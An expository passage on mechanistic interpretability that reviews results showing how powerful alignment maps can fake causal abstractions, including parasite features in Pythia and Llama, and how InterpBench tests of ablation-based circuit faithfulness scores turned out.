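Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that there is no limit to what an unrestricted map can hide. If the map may be as complicated as we like, we can align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets five conditions:

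- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable by some setting of the activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one node to spare in each layer.
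- The network gives the right answers.

The alignment is perfect for all interchange interventions, including swaps that use values from other swaps. The only constraints on the map are that it must be reversible and must treat each layer separately.

A network with only four possible inputs, numbered 1 to 4, can show the idea. Each input puts the hidden layer in a different state, and we can relabel those states however we like as long as no two share a label. We label the state for input 1 as (1, 1), the state for input 2 as (2, 2), and so on, and let the first coordinate stand for some variable in the algorithm.

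Swapping that variable from input 4 into input 2 gives the label (4, 2). No input produces a state with this label, so we can attach it to any unused state, and we choose one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Of the 16 pairs of base and source, four pair an input with itself and change nothing. We choose states for the other 12 in the same way, so all 16 swaps agree with the algorithm. We can align a different algorithm with the same network by choosing those 12 states differently.

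The full proof does this one layer at a time. For the states that arise without a swap at the current layer, the map gives each coordinate a value that identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are only countably many such states and uncountably many numbers. Each coordinate then determines the variable it stands for, and the spare coordinate carries information about earlier variables forward.

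Swaps at that layer create new combinations of coordinates, but again only countably many. Uncountably many states produce each answer, so every new combination can have its own state that produces the right answer.

The map in this proof works as a lookup table. It runs the algorithm, and the network only turns the selected state into an answer. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and every input, so Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited sample, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

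### What happens with trained maps

Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map to see how far the problem arises in practice. The simplest used sets of individual nodes. The second used rotations, as DAS normally does. The third used reversible neural networks, whose complexity they could vary.

They first tested a network with three layers of 16 nodes that got over 99% of answers right on the matching-pairs task. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third, which would suggest that the network computes the two comparisons early on. But with the most powerful maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. These maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

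But the maps failed on a third algorithm, which stores the first shape and does the rest in one step. With every kind of map, its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance level. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first shape but the maps lacked the capacity to use it. Training can therefore fail to find a map that exists in theory.

Sutter and colleagues found more worrying results in language models. They used the name task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm records in one inner variable whether the person giving something away was named first or second, and answers with the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but with a powerful map, the IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

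This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. An untrained model scrambles its input without losing it, so a powerful map can recover who was named first and choose activations that lead to the right name. The two smallest models had lower IIA after training than before, possibly because their activations became harder for the map to use.

In the largest model, IIA depended heavily on the map. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. It was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that rotations can also learn a little of the task.

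### Is a linear map safe?

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and many researchers do. Muratore and Mathis do so partly because of Sutter and colleagues' result. Some evidence also suggests that language models store many variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful linear alignments for tasks including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar, and they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model had been shown to store non-linearly. But small recurrent networks store some variables non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a real variable.

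A linear map can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when a network has two unrelated directions in its activations. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output.

Consider a network that adds two-digit numbers. Let c be 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. Let s be the position along another direction, where raising s by 1 adds 10 to the network's answer. On ordinary inputs s is always 0, and the network finds its answers by some route that doesn't involve c. A researcher proposes that the network stores a carry and adds it to the tens digit, and aligns the carry with u in these new coordinates:

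u = c

v = s − c

The base is 27 + 64, where c is 1, and the source is 18 + 11, where c is 0. In the new coordinates, the base is (1, −1) and the source is (0, 0). Replacing the base's u with the source's gives (0, −1). Converting back to the original coordinates gives c = 0 and s = v + u = −1, so the answer drops from 91 to 81, as it should if the network had lost its carry. Swaps in the other direction add 10, and swaps between inputs with the same carry change nothing. The IIA is perfect, but the map created the connection between c and s. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

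A rotation can make the same kind of connection, but more weakly. If the two directions are at right angles, swapping along one rotated axis can shift s by at most half the difference in c, whereas a general linear map can amplify the shift as much as needed. The halfway direction in the copying network worked this way. But a parasite feature doesn't require a dormant pathway, because the network may use both directions for other purposes.

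Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always make this connection when two such directions exist and the two groups of inputs are compact enough. The groups must be compact because a swap within a group also moves the activations a little, which must not change the answer. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

To test whether this happens in real models, they used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they aligned a rule that no competent speaker would follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Swapping the learned variable from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" made plural verbs more likely. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

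Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, and checking the model's ordinary outputs would refute it. The carry is a more serious case because it is a plausible part of a correct algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier research had failed to align the carry using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

Three findings suggest that this carry is a parasite:

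- When Sutter and colleagues moved activations around in the two learned dimensions, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the answers changed along the other. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions were not at right angles.
- Removing both dimensions from the model left its accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing two random dimensions.
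- The same difference between inputs could be connected to changes in the answer other than 10.

The small drop in accuracy is not decisive, since other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. The third finding is harder to dismiss, because we wouldn't expect a real carry to work equally well as an instruction to add some other number. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form, but the successful alignment isn't good evidence that it does.

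### New inputs and untrained networks

Defenders of causal abstraction have a broader answer that depends less on the type of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected to loose definitions of what it means for a physical object to run a program, because a sufficiently contrived mapping could match almost any object with almost any program.

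Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limits on the map, each of these networks implements each algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation explains something.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the same method to work with arrows once the child can tell up from down. A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which linear alignments helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

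An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the test sentences shared no names with the sentences used to train the map, the IIA on the name task was low. The perfect scores on untrained models also came from sentences left out of the map's training, but those sentences shared names with the training sentences. Holding out examples at random is therefore too weak a test. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that should not matter if the explanation is right, just as a person's name should not matter when the task is to find who received a gift.

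New inputs are less certain to expose a parasite feature. The parasite features in Pythia and Llama passed the intervention tests on held-out examples. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects probably works for many kinds of sentence, and a direction that makes plural verbs more likely may too. If both do, a false connection between them would also generalise. A researcher would need to test the two directions separately, or try to attach the same variable to an absurd output.

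A simpler check is to compare a trained network with an untrained copy. If the same kind of map does equally well on both, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. The eight-layer map fails this check on the name task. Rotations do better, since their IIA rose as the model learned.

Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy can also miss a parasite feature, because training probably creates both of the directions the feature connects, and the untrained copy may lack them. The alignment would then score much higher on the trained model and look genuine. An absurd algorithm is a better control in this case because the trained model still has all its usual directions. If the method can also make gender control the number of a verb, its success with a carry is weaker evidence for the explanation.

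### If it predicts and controls, does it matter?

Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care whether it normally uses the variable. Muratore and Mathis designed their method partly for steering. After training, the method can set a model's answer to one the user chooses without copying activations from another input, and it did so in 94.8% of held-out requests.

Geiger and colleagues point out that even a contrived map guarantees full control over the network with respect to the algorithm's variables, because every edit to the algorithm corresponds to some edit to the network with the predicted result. This control has little practical use in the lookup table, because whoever built the table had to know the right answer for each swap in advance and learns nothing new from the network.

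The carry explanation for Llama is more useful than the lookup table, but it still misleads an engineer who plans an edit other than a swap. If the model relied on the two learned dimensions for carrying, removing them should cause errors on many sums with a carry or many without one, but accuracy hardly changed. The explanation predicts the effect of swaps correctly and the effect of removal wrongly, so it isn't interventionally faithful if both edits are allowed.

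Geiger and colleagues adopt the usual meaning of "represents", under which part of a system represents something only if it contains information about that thing, the system uses the information for the task, and the part can be wrong. The two dimensions in Llama contain information about whether a sum has a carry, but there is little sign that the model uses that information to add.

### Networks whose circuit is known

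So far the evidence that an explanation is wrong has been indirect. A benchmark called InterpBench allows a more direct check, because it consists of small models built around a specified circuit. Geng and colleagues used ten of them to find out whether faithfulness scores favour the known circuit over rivals of the same size. (These are ablation scores for subcircuits, not IIA.)

They made the rivals by replacing part of the known circuit, from a single component up to three quarters of it, with up to 30 versions for each amount replaced. As before, a pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on separate prompts. The table gives the share of pairs containing the known circuit that were misranked.

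| | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten models | 2.9% | 4.9% | 30.6% |
| Lowest for any model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest for any model | 9.3% | 15.6% | 77.2% |

Resampling usually ranked these pairs correctly, though it had the same built-in advantage as in the tests on published circuits. Zero ablation was unreliable. On one model, it misranked 72% of the pairs, and the circuits it wrongly preferred agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the circuits it ranked lower.

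No ablation method was best in every case. On two of the models, mean ablation misranked no pairs, while resampling misranked 1.1% and 6.7%. Even a low error rate can matter to someone who picks the top-scoring circuit from a long list, because one overrated circuit is enough to push the known circuit out of first place.

Changing the metric made less difference than changing the ablation. Geng and colleagues compared three metrics, using resampling, across the ten models and four published circuits. The metric based on the whole probability distribution misranked 3.7% of pairs of rival circuits, compared with 6.1% for the gap between logits and 5.2% for the gap between probabilities. Agreement among the metrics did not guarantee a correct ranking, since on the ten models all three ranked the worse circuit higher in about 3% of comparisons. In nearly half of those cases, that circuit was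 worse by at least five percentage points.

These figures measure how well a score predicts behaviour, which is easier than identifying the true circuit. Geng and colleagues also ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based discovery method, on the same models and set it to return circuits of the known size. It produced 25 to 30 different circuits for each model. On average, these circuits agreed with the full model more often than the known circuit did on nine of the ten models, and equally often on the tenth. For one model, they averaged 100% agreement, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit.

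The comparison may put the known circuits at a slight disadvantage. The benchmark specifies them as lists of nodes, and Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from each node, including some that may do nothing. A method that chooses connections freely can pick the same number of more useful ones. Still, someone who didn't know how these models were built and chose the circuit that best reproduced their behaviour would usually have chosen a different circuit from the one the designers put there.
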